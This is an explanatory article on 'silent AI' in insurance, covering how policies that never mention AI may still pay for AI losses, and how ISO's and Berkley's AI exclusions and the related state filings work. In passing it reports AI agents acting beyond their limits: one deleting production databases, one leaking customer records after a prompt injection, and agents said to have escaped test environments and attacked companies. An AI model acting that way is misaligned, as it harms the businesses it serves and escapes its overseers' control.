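# Silent AI and insurers' AI exclusions in commercial policies

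## How policies that never mention AI come to cover AI losses

Silent AI is the possibility that an insurance policy covers losses involving artificial intelligence when its wording neither expressly grants nor excludes that cover. Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of trouble, such as an injured customer or a data breach. Insurers wrote and priced most of these policies before companies began to use AI systems for customer service and drafting, so who pays for a loss caused by such a system depends on wording written without AI in mind. A legal blog post, Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), locates the exposure in professional indemnity, public liability and cyber policies, and in directors' and officers' policies, which cover claims against a company's leaders. Since 2024 some insurers have drafted clauses that exclude AI losses, and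 US insurers have had standard wordings for such exclusions since January 2026. How much cover those clauses remove depends on what the silent policies would have paid without them.

### The promise and the exclusions

A liability policy pays for claims that other people bring against the policyholder (the insured). Under the standard American general liability policy, the basic liability policy for businesses, the insurer makes a broad promise to pay damages that the insured legally owes for bodily injury or property damage (Coverage A) and for a list of other wrongs, such as defamation, called personal and advertising injury (Coverage B). The insurer usually also promises to defend the insured in court. In most US states, that duty begins once the allegations in a lawsuit could fall within the coverage, even if they later prove false. Exclusions then remove some claims from the coverage,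 such as those for pollution or for harm that the insured intended.

In a dispute, the insured must first show that the loss falls within the policy's coverage. The insurer must then show that an exclusion applies. Courts read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it, nearly always the insurer. American courts do this more readily than English ones, which tend to use the rule only when other methods of interpretation have failed.

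An insurer's promise to pay usually describes a kind of harm without naming the tool that caused it. A promise to pay for accidental injury includes injuries that involve software, unless the policy excludes them, so an insurer can cover AI losses without ever having considered AI.

The business that uses an AI system (the deployer) also has limited means of recovering its losses from the developer. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide*, which the insurer wrote for its customers, warns that claimants may hold a company responsible for harmful output because it authorised the system and relied on it, even where the vendor contributed to the failure. The vendor's contract often limits what the company can then recover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow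 Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The large developers do indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, but most other losses stay with the deployer, and so with its insurers if a policy covers them.

### Silence and cover

In its *AI 2023 Fact Sheet* (2023), the insurance broker Aon identifies three ways policies treat AI. Affirmative cover expressly protects against AI losses, while a specific exclusion removes that protection. All other policies are silent on AI, which Aon describes as a source of additional ambiguity.

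A policy that doesn't mention AI doesn't necessarily cover AI losses, so CSIS overstates the case when it describes today's blanket policies as "generally agreed to cover AI". Coverage A doesn't apply when a customer loses money but suffers no injury or damage to property, whether a clerk or a chatbot made the mistake. An older exclusion that doesn't mention AI can also defeat a claim. Jones Day's *Anticipating Artificial Insurer Defenses* (2024) points to exclusions for electronic data and for cyber incidents in directors' and officers' policies, and advises companies to have them removed or to have securities claims carved out of them. It also points to conduct exclusions, for fraud or deliberate violations of law. Some of these apply if the misconduct occurred "in fact", which gives an insurer more room to contest a claim.

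A policy that doesn't mention AI may still suit the buyer. Lockton, a broker that places such policies, advises in its *Spotlight* that AI-specific wording is "often not required and sometimes not recommended", depending on the client's industry, uses of AI and existing policies. Broad wording that already covers the loss may be worth more than narrow AI coverage with its own definitions and a sublimit (a cap below the policy's overall limit).

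### Four losses under three silent policies

Suppose a business holds a general liability policy, a professional indemnity policy and a cyber policy, none of which mentions AI. Professional indemnity, called errors and omissions (E&O) in the US, covers claims that a firm's service or advice caused loss. A cyber policy covers losses and claims from data breaches and network attacks. Wordings vary a good deal, so this section describes the probable result under common ones.

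**A chatbot promises a refund the firm does not offer.** In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the tribunal held the airline responsible for information on its own website.

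General liability probably does not cover such a claim, because the passenger lost only money and misrepresentation is not on the Coverage B list. The cyber policy is also unlikely to pay, since nobody broke into anything. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* contrasts the usual triggers of cyber cover, a security incident or a personal data breach, with a chatbot that invents a fact. The remaining option is professional indemnity, which routinely covers careless misstatements. But answering customers' questions has to count as part of the insured service, and an airline or a shop may have no such policy. The insurer might also argue that an honoured refund is a price adjustment rather than damages. Lockton (2026) describes a similar scenario in *Ready or Not*, a report by its reinsurance arm, Lockton Re, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance. In that scenario, a chatbot makes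 incorrect warranty commitments without any breach or malice, and the loss can fall outside the usual cyber and liability triggers.

C$812 is far below the deductible (the part of a loss that the insured bears) in most business policies. The case would matter to an insurer if the chatbot had given thousands of passengers the same answer. The insurer and the insured would then have to settle whether there was one loss or thousands, each with its own deductible. Policies deal with this through aggregation clauses, which treat related claims as one. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, commenting on a Lloyd's Market Association report, expect these clauses to be hard to apply when an AI tool repeats an error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policies specify what unites claims into a single loss, for example whether similar false outputs from one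 bad dataset count as one.

**An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor.** Suppose the text falsely states that a rival's heaters failed a safety test, and the marketing department publishes it unread. The rival's claim probably falls under Coverage B of the general liability policy, which covers written material that libels a business or disparages its goods. The standard form excludes material the insured knew was false when publishing it, but here the insured did not know. Its failure to check the text helps preserve coverage, although it looks bad in the defamation suit.

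An advertising agency would be worse off, because the standard form excludes most Coverage B claims against firms in the advertising and publishing business. The agency would look to professional indemnity or a separate media liability policy, and some cyber policies might also cover the claim. Covington's *Generative AI Loss Adds New Risk Area to Insurance Policies* (2023) notes that many specialised cyber policies extend to "media acts", such as misuse of copyright and trademarks. If an extension also includes defamation, two insurers may dispute their shares of the loss. The sums claimed can be large. Rosanes reports that Wolf River Electric, a US solar installer, is suing Google for at least $110 million over statements about it in Google's AI Overviews, though Google is the system's developer and not an advertiser using someone else's.

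**AI-written instructions lead to an injury.** A maker of cleaning products uses an AI system to draft its labels, one label recommends mixing two chemicals, and a customer inhales the gas. This is the clearest example of silent cover among the four cases. The customer has suffered bodily injury by accident, and the standard general liability form counts instructions and warnings as part of the product. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* also assigns physical harm from AI-based machinery to general liability. Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury.

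Coverage is less certain if the instructions are professional work, such as a maintenance procedure from an engineering firm. General liability policies for such firms often exclude professional services. The firm would then have to claim on its professional indemnity policy, but some of those policies exclude bodily injury, so the firm could have no cover under either.

**An AI agent releases customer data to an attacker.** An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with little or no human oversight. An attacker sends a company's agent a message containing a hidden instruction (prompt injection), and the agent emails out customer records. The company would naturally turn to its cyber policy to cover the cost of notifying customers and their claims against it. If the policy requires unauthorised access to a computer system, the insurer can argue that the attacker never gained access,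 because the agent had permission to read the records and send email. A trigger based on the wrongful disclosure of personal data avoids that argument. Trout and colleagues describe an incident that better fits the older wording, which requires unauthorised access. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform, and gained access to its database within two hours.

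General liability is unlikely to pay here, because many US policies exclude the disclosure of personal information under wording much older than the AI exclusions. Professional indemnity might pay if the company held the records as part of a service to clients.

Chubb tells its customers that many AI incidents may trigger several policies at once. It includes crime and directors' and officers' policies as well as the three used here. For instance, a leak of customer data could lead to a cyber claim and then to a suit alleging that the directors failed to supervise the agent.

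### The precedent of silent cyber

Silent AI is named after silent cyber, an earlier problem in which property and liability policies could cover computer attacks their insurers had not priced. The best-known example is NotPetya, malware that spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and disabled their computers. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its broad property policies. Its insurers relied on an old exclusion for hostile or warlike action, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court read the exclusion narrowly and held that it did not apply.

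In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, issued a bulletin requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether cyber losses were covered or excluded. The requirement took effect for property policies in January 2020 and for other classes in stages after that. Many insurers chose to exclude cyber losses, which sent buyers to the separate cyber policies already on the market. CSIS dates the early, narrow cyber exclusions to the late 1990s and the standalone specialty market to the 2010s, and estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers still define a "cyber event" differently, according to Trout and colleagues. The law firm Fenwick sees AI following the same path from silence to exclusions and separate products, but faster and with a more fragmented response from insurers.

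The analogy with silent cyber fits the origin of the problem better than it fits the solution. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* observes that cyber risk shows up in specific events, such as a ransomware attack, while AI output becomes part of a company's own conduct, such as the advice it gives and the people it hires. Bill Pieroni of the insurance software company DXC told the publication that with silent cyber "you could wall that off". A property insurer can exclude damage from malicious code and still insure buildings against fire. But if a professional indemnity insurer excludes AI from the policy of an accounting firm whose staff draft everything with AI, it excludes much of the firm's work.

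Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine compares cyber and AI risks in a contribution to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank. According to Asaka, cyber insurance deals mainly with outside attacks, and insurers have fairly well-established ways to rate a company's defences, often from public data. AI risks also include bias and false output from the product itself, and individual companies hold the evidence about these internally.

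Insurance Insider expects that silent AI could appear as more frequent claims in lines of business where insurers' reserves are already under pressure, without one defining event. A single AI event comparable to the NotPetya cyberattack is still conceivable, however. According to figures that Trout and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of the enterprise market for access to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run. A defect in one model could cause losses at many policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation. Accumulation is harder to manage when policies are silent on AI, because the insurer's exposure to the model is spread across policies that do not record it.

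### How large is the exposure?

Estimates of silent AI exposure have little data behind them, partly because insurers collect little information about AI use when they write a policy. The Lloyd's Market Association gave this reason when it concluded, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that most answers to its mid-2025 survey of 144 market participants rested on opinion.

According to Lockton Re's February 2026 report *Ready or Not*, as quoted by CSIS, general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", so the gap between what they intend to cover and what they do cover is probably growing. Armilla, which co-wrote the report, has an interest in that conclusion, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reaches a similar one. It says general, professional and product liability policies may pay for AI claims that insurers neither intended to cover nor priced.

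Trout and colleagues give the most specific number, reporting that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Their July 2026 report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers. Rosanes notes critics' objection that AIUC stands to gain from the growth of specialist cover. But a footnote attributes the figure to Aon's 2026 fact sheet. The bibliography lists that fact sheet as accessed on 31 December 2025, so the "March 2026" date is puzzling.

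Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show how large insurers' silent AI exposure is, because the total is unknown. Insurers have no exposure to losses they have effectively excluded, and they have so far sold little affirmative AI cover, so almost all of their remaining exposure must be silent, whether the total is a hundred million dollars or a hundred billion. The share may also differ widely between lines of insurance. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers moved from silence to either express AI terms or outright exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. If that shift was broad, an average of 90% would overstate the silent share in that line.

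Some evidence suggests that losses have begun. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, also reported by Rosanes, one in five insurance professionals said that their insureds had already suffered losses linked to AI risk. This figure is a share of respondents, so it does not show how many claims were made, how much money was involved, or which policies paid.

A table in the Geneva Association report, by contrast, appears to show very little cover. Jia and colleagues set 14 AI risks against 8 types of policy. CSIS counts 13 of the 112 cells as "available", 9 as "limited" and 90 as "excluded", and presents the result as showing that insurers are retreating from AI. That reading is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that existing policies generally cover AI.

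The table does not show that insurers are retreating from AI risks. It is adapted from one in Aon's 2023 fact sheet, which predates the present wave of AI exclusions. Aon described the original as "common coverage starting points" that vary with each risk. In both versions, the third category's full label is "excluded, unless customised contingent liability added" (apart from spelling), and neither version has a category for policies that are silent on AI. In most of the 90 cells, "excluded" probably means only that this type of policy does not cover that type of loss. An employment policy, for example, does not pay for a product recall, whether or not AI is involved. Some cells may reflect real but old exclusions, such as the exclusion of patent claims from general liability policies.

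If each of the 14 risks had exactly one policy that covered it in full, the table would show 14 cells as available and 98 as excluded, yet a business that bought all eight policies would have no gap. Aon did see material gaps, and CSIS notes that some risks have no cover in any column. Those empty rows are better evidence of missing insurance than the total of 90. Jia and colleagues also write that many cyber and E&O policies are starting to exclude generative AI risks, but this is a separate observation about 2025 that a 2023 table cannot confirm.

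## What the AI exclusions say and what they would remove

Liability policies cover kinds of harm, but the new exclusions remove coverage based on the technology involved. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* notes that the legal character of a claim normally decides which policy covers it, whatever software was involved. Under an AI exclusion, an insurer may accept that a customer was hurt and that the policy covers such injuries, and still refuse to pay because an AI program wrote the product's label.

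### ISO's three endorsements

Many US insurers base their general liability policies on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO's three AI exclusions are endorsements, pages attached to a policy that change its terms. Insurers have been able to attach them since January 2026 but don't have to. PropertyCasualty360, a trade publication, reprints all three.

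CG 40 47, the broadest exclusion, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage (Coverage A) and for personal and advertising injury (Coverage B) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies only to Coverage B. CG 35 08, which ISO published with CG 40 48, amends a separate coverage part that some firms buy for harm caused by products they have sold or work they have finished.

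The exclusion in each form is very short, contains no exceptions and doesn't specify who must have used the AI. It could therefore apply to an injury caused by a supplier's AI-written instructions even if the insured had never used AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the US association of independent insurance agents, also reports concern about the exclusions' breadth. Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, found that the definitions do not separate a company's internal AI tools from third-party services, and they predict a "broad sweep" when claims arrive.

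PropertyCasualty360 describes the endorsements as clarifying that general liability policies were never meant to cover AI exposure, but it also concludes that attaching one will generally reduce coverage, because nothing specifically excluded AI before. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and lawyers for policyholders can use the second. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* argues that if an insurer needed an AI exclusion in 2026, its 2022 or 2023 policy may well have covered AI claims. The older wording will matter for some time, because many general liability policies pay for injuries that happen during the policy period even if the claim comes years later. An insurer can answer that it added the exclusion only to avoid disputes, and courts only sometimes accept the policyholder's inference.

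### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley took a different approach with a long, detailed exclusion that it calls "absolute". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of the following:

- the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by any person or entity;
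- the insured's statements about AI, including its business plans for AI and its assessment of the threats AI poses;
- violations of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about AI;
- demands or legal requirements that the company investigate or respond to the risks of AI.

The clause on use includes promises made by a chatbot. It also includes failing to detect content that someone else made with AI, so a company can lose cover without using any AI itself. Ropes & Gray describe a fraud in which criminals used a deepfake to impersonate the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup and obtained $25 million in transfers. If shareholders sued a company's directors over weak controls after such a fraud, an insurer whose policy contains this exclusion could refuse the claim.

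The clause on statements is just as broad. If a publisher assured investors that chatbots would not take its readers, and the readers then left, the exclusion would apply to a shareholder suit over that assurance. According to National Law Review, insurers will probably use the exclusion first against "AI washing" suits, in which shareholders accuse a company of misrepresenting its AI.

The June 2024 edition of form PC 51380 amends the directors' and officers', employment practices and fiduciary parts of a policy (fiduciary coverage is for claims over the running of pension and benefit plans). The form does not amend an E&O part, although National Law Review and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) both describe it as a form for directors' and officers', E&O and fiduciary policies.

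E&O, or professional indemnity, is the cover most likely to pay when a chatbot misinforms a customer, and it remains in place unless Berkley uses the same text on another form. The exclusion does apply to employment practices cover, which pays for claims by staff and job applicants. An employer accused of rejecting applicants through a biased AI screening tool would therefore find the exclusion in the policy meant to cover discrimination claims.

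### Which software the definitions include

ISO's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk based the definition on government sources and on definitions from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators.

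Berkley's definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of an AI system. A broad definition is useful in regulation because a law can include many systems and then impose strict duties on only a few. An exclusion has no such later step, so it removes cover for every system that meets the definition.

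The two definitions treat some ordinary office software differently. A translation program learns from data and produces text, so both definitions include it. A spam filter, a credit-scoring model and a sales forecast produce predictions or decisions, so they are AI under Berkley's definition but probably not generative AI under ISO's. A spreadsheet that applies a typed-in formula is probably outside both. A customer service program that selects scripted answers by fixed rules is probably outside both too, although Berkley's claims staff could argue otherwise because its wording expressly mentions chatbots.

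An insurer would probably lose if it argued that ISO's exclusion covers a fraud filter that returns "decline" when a shop submits a payment. The word "responses" in ISO's definition creates some doubt, because the filter does respond in the everyday sense. But the defined term is "generative artificial intelligence", and courts read unclear exclusions against the insurer.

Read literally, Berkley's definition includes machine assistance that companies relied on for years before generative AI, as Policyholder Pulse points out. National Law Review also objects that the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges who must apply the definition are not AI engineers and will read it differently. This problem is less serious because courts handle technical questions with the help of expert witnesses.

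### The four cases under the exclusions

ISO's broadest form, CG 40 47, would probably remove cover for two of the four losses in the previous section. In the simpler case, the defamatory advertisement, an AI system wrote the false statement, so both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would remove the Coverage B protection the advertiser probably had. Berkley's form would not affect that protection because it does not amend general liability policies.

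CG 40 47 would probably also remove cover for the customer injured by AI-written instructions, while CG 40 48 would not. The manufacturer could argue that its own failure to check the label caused the injury, but the dangerous instruction came from the AI system. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a related scenario, in which a company uses AI to investigate workplace incidents and the output contributes to a worker's injury. The scenario comes from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells AI-assisted investigation software. For the AI exclusion to make a difference, the worker would usually have to be a contractor's employee, because the standard general liability form already excludes most injuries to the insured's own staff.

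CG 40 47 removes no cover for the chatbot's refund promise, because general liability never covered a customer's purely financial loss. Berkley's exclusion expressly mentions chatbot promises, but it appears in policies that seldom pay customers' claims. The main concern is professional indemnity cover. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a wording that some insurers have introduced to exclude claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. In a professional indemnity policy, that wording would remove cover for the refund claim if the chatbot was generative.

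The leak of customer records was probably outside general liability too, and ISO's forms do not amend the cyber policy that would pay first. Berkley's exclusion, which expressly includes inadequate AI policies, procedures and training, would matter later if shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the agent. Berkley's wording is far broader than ISO's, but in these four cases it mostly affects lawsuits that follow the original loss.

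### Inspection systems and AI agents

Some costly AI failures may fall outside ISO's exclusion. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Insurers fear this kind of accumulation. But a typical inspection system only sorts parts into good and bad. If sorting does not count as creating "content or responses", Coverage A would still pay for injuries caused by the bad parts.

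The answer may depend on which model the factory bought. Some inspection systems use a general-purpose model that can also describe a defect in words. ISO's definition is based on what a system can create, so that model would count as generative AI even if it was only sorting parts at the time. The manufacturer could also argue that the injuries arose out of bad manufacturing, which the AI merely failed to catch. Berkley's definition plainly includes inspection decisions, so an insurer that copied it into a general liability policy would avoid the dispute over what is generative.

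AI agents pose a difficulty because they cause harm by acting. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. Such an agent acts by writing commands, which are text or code, so it fits ISO's definition fairly easily. But CG 40 47 would remove no coverage here, because the standard general liability form does not treat electronic data as tangible property.

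Physical damage is a better test. Suppose an AI agent managing a building's heating turns it off in January, and burst pipes flood the tenant below. If the agent runs on a language model, CG 40 47 probably applies. If it is a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator, the parties could argue about whether it was "trained on data" and whether a signal to a boiler counts as a response. Berkley's definition leaves little room for that argument because it refers to decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments".

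According to Insuraviews' analysts, as reported by Big “I”, insurers' own definitions in filings increasingly name autonomous agents alongside large language models and image generators. ISO was reportedly drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI in July 2026. Insurance Journal's interview with Verisk that month mentions only the three generative AI forms, and it is unclear whether ISO has released anything since.

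Cyber insurers also face the question of whether an AI agent can be an attacker. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wordings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, though no damage was reported. Ropes & Gray add that most technology E&O and general liability wordings were written on the assumption that a human makes the decisions, and expect insurers to consider further exclusions as the use of agents spreads.

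### How far "arising out of" reaches

American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so a cause need not be the main or last one. Suppose a restaurant drafts its staff rota with a chatbot, the rota leaves one evening without a cleaner, and a customer slips on a wet floor. A different rota might have prevented the fall, so on the broadest reading CG 40 47 would remove cover for it, even though general liability insurance exists to pay for ordinary accidents like this.

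Marsh, an insurance broker for businesses, objects to broad exclusions on the grounds that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss where AI is part of an existing risk. The quote is from Nick Studer, who runs the company's risk business, in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

The restaurant would have good counterarguments, however. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have refused to let such phrases automatically bar every claim remotely connected to the excluded conduct. They have found coverage where the injury could have happened without that conduct, and managers can forget to schedule cleaners without using a chatbot. If a lawsuit combines AI-related allegations with others that the policy may cover, the insurer must generally defend the whole suit.

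The wording "in any way involving" is harder on policyholders because it requires almost no causal link. Dubose and Van Houten observe that it is easy to imagine generative AI being involved somewhere in the chain of events. Under the wording "actual or alleged use", which also appears in Berkley's exclusion, a plaintiff's mistaken allegation about AI could remove cover for a claim that turns out to have nothing to do with AI.

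ISO's AI forms do not contain the word "alleged". ISO's new assault exclusion, which PropertyCasualty360 reprints beside the AI forms, applies to the "actual, alleged or threatened" assault of any person. A policyholder could argue that ISO left the word out on purpose, and that an insurer must therefore prove AI's part in the injury before refusing to pay damages.

Policyholders' lawyers also argue that a sufficiently broad exclusion leaves the policy covering almost nothing. Courts have often refused to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover the insured bought. Policyholder Pulse expects this argument to become stronger as AI tools become part of marketing, customer service and hiring. At present it seems weak for a restaurant, which keeps most of its cover under any sensible reading of CG 40 47, and much stronger for a company that sells AI-generated content. An insurer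 can also defeat the argument by accepting a narrow reading of the exclusion, but most policyholders want that reading anyway. According to Insuraviews' analysts, the reasons states have given for rejecting AI exclusions include overly broad language and missing definitions of generative AI.

Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's endorsements, defended them to Insurance Journal, saying that without exclusions to give them some stability, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". That is a fair point about a business whose AI use an underwriter cannot assess, since a general liability policy without AI cover is better than no policy. It is a reason to have some exclusion available, but it does not explain why the exclusion needs to apply to a restaurant's rota. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told the same publication that aggressive exclusions could make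 policies less attractive, and that some insurers may prefer to charge for the risk.

No court appears to have settled these questions. In July 2026 McMullin said there was no bellwether case on how courts will interpret AI exclusions, and in December Lyons was still writing about future coverage disputes. McMullin expects the first lawsuits to involve E&O and directors' and officers' policies, where AI litigation is already common.

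### Narrower exclusions and sublimits

Insurers could limit their exposure with narrower exclusions. CG 40 48, for example, leaves cover for bodily injury and property damage in place. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* advises policyholders to ask insurers to remove phrases such as "arising out of" and to add exceptions that restore cover for incidental AI use, negligence, bodily injury, property damage and security failures.

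The requested exception for negligence would restore most of the cover in a typical liability policy, so few insurers that want an AI exclusion are likely to grant it. An exception for bodily injury and property damage would turn CG 40 47 into CG 40 48. The exception for incidental use looks more promising, because it would protect the restaurant and still exclude a business that sells AI output, but the parties would need to define "incidental" carefully.

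Insuraviews' analysts predict that some insurers will adopt blanket AI exclusions, while others will adopt exclusions that restore cover for AI use that is disclosed and auditable. Some insurers already require companies to disclose their AI use and governance as a condition of cover, according to Ropes & Gray. Under such a term, a company with poor records could have its claim denied as well as pay a higher premium.

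Insurers can also cap AI losses with a sublimit. Life Insurance International, summarising a *Financial Times* report, describes a QBE sublimit for LLMjacking, in which criminals break into a company's language model account and use it at the company's expense. A cyber policy with a $5 million limit would pay about $250,000 for this. Beazley has drafted terms that restrict payment for AI-related regulatory breaches, but said the wording was still in development and not part of any active policy. The report puts both insurers' caps on specified AI losses at roughly 10% of the policy's value, although QBE's $250,000 is 5% of $5 million.

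QBE denies that it is retreating from AI risk and says that conventional cyber losses from an AI-related event remain fully covered. QBE (2025) presented its LLMjacking and AI regulatory terms as new coverages when it announced them in July 2025. The broker Assured (2026) sides with QBE, arguing that most cyber policies did not expressly cover LLMjacking and that the sublimit makes payment more certain. Other brokers and lawyers fear that insurers will extend such sublimits to more AI risks.

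Whether QBE's sublimit adds or removes cover depends on what the silent policy would have paid. If an older cyber policy would have treated the stolen usage as an ordinary intrusion and covered the charges in full, a company with a $5 million loss is $4.75 million worse off. If the older policy would have paid nothing, the company gains $250,000. Assured knows of no insurer that has denied a cyber claim because AI was involved. That is mildly reassuring about the older policies, but it also means few people have tested them.

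Cyber insurers differ in how they cover AI. Daniel Winn, a broker at Jensten London Markets, says in Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that some insurers grant affirmative AI cover up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap it at around £250,000. Fenwick warns that an affirmative endorsement can itself narrow cover if it protects only the scenarios it lists.

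## Which insurers filed exclusions, and how far they use them

An AI exclusion affects a business only when an insurer attaches it to that business's policy. Before that, the insurer or ISO drafts the wording, the insurer files it with state regulators, and in many states the insurer must wait for approval. News reports often merge these steps and describe a request to a regulator as if the insurer had already withdrawn cover. There is good evidence that insurers have drafted and filed AI exclusions, but much less evidence of how many policies contain one.

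### How states review policy wordings

Each US state regulates insurance separately, so an insurer that wants to use a new exclusion nationwide usually has to file it in each state. Some states must approve an exclusion before an insurer may use it. Others let the insurer use it once it is filed, though the regulator can object later. Big “I” also describes laws that treat an exclusion as approved if the state doesn't reject it by a deadline. Insurers therefore have a reason to file an exclusion before deciding whether to use it.

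Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not require it to. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool", which underwriters may apply only to customers they consider high-risk.

State filings also miss part of the market. Surplus lines insurers cover risks that admitted insurers (those licensed in the state) decline. States largely exempt the wording of surplus lines policies from review, so these insurers can add an AI exclusion without leaving any public record. Justin Camara, who runs the US business of the insurer CFC, says AI and the limits of state regulation are pushing more risk into surplus lines (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*).

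### The filings of 2024 and 2025

Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is on a form dated June 2024, but it drew little attention until lawyers began writing about it in 2025. ISO announced a multistate filing of its generative AI endorsements in July 2025. Insurers began filing the ISO forms a month later, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). In October 2025 the trade publication The Insurer reviewed state filings and named Berkley, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia as insurers with AI exclusions.

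The *Financial Times* reported on 23 November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities from AI tools such as chatbots and agents. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* and S&P Global's coverage are all based on this report, so they don't independently confirm it.

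**AIG** filed generative AI exclusions. It told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". But it told the *Financial Times* that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions at that time. Approval would let it use them later.

**Great American** also filed a request. The retellings of the *Financial Times* report don't describe the request's wording or the company's plans, so they don't show whether it attached an exclusion to any policy. Big “I” lists Great American among the top filers of early 2026, but it is unclear whether that ranking counts only AI exclusions.

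**Berkley** filed an exclusion, but sources conflict on whether it was in use in 2025. The Decoder writes that Berkley "proposed" the exclusion, and PYMNTS writes that the company wanted to block claims involving AI. Insurance Journal says the exclusion was "introduced last year", meaning 2025, for use in several kinds of policy. These descriptions could both be true if some states had accepted the form while others were still reviewing it. "Introduced" may also mean only that Berkley had made the form available to its underwriters. Insurance Journal couldn't reach the company for comment in July 2026. None of these accounts identifies a policy that contained the clause, so its use in 2025 is unproven.

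### Approvals in 2026

The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* reported on 23 April 2026 that states had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS's summary. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Travelers was also among the filers, and CSIS also lists Tokio Marine and Fairfax Financial.

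Insuraviews gives a much lower approval rate. It found that regulators had approved over 41% of the forms filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026 and disapproved less than 1%, Big “I” reports. Many of the rest were probably still pending, and insurers may have withdrawn others. Regulators approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. The Information may have counted older requests, which regulators had had more time to decide.

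Both figures suggest that regulators seldom reject an AI exclusion. An Insuraviews presenter said that regulators usually reject new kinds of wording more often, and concluded that they see these exclusions as "a standard risk management tool". Besides the drafting faults already mentioned, regulators rejected exclusions for removing the insurer's duty to defend and for conflicting with new state AI laws.

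Approval rates measure what regulators will allow and are little guide to what insurers then do. A form's effective date is only the date from which the insurer may use it, so PYMNTS's statement that the exclusions "began taking effect as early as January" does not show that insurers were using them by then. CSIS describes insurers as "stripping AI from existing policies", but its evidence is mainly filings, which do not themselves change any policy.

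### What the counts of filings measure

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The US has well over two thousand such insurers, but the named filers include some of the largest. The filings may represent fewer than 60 separate decisions, because a large group owns many insurance companies and can file the same wording through each. Insuraviews found that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings it examined, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%.

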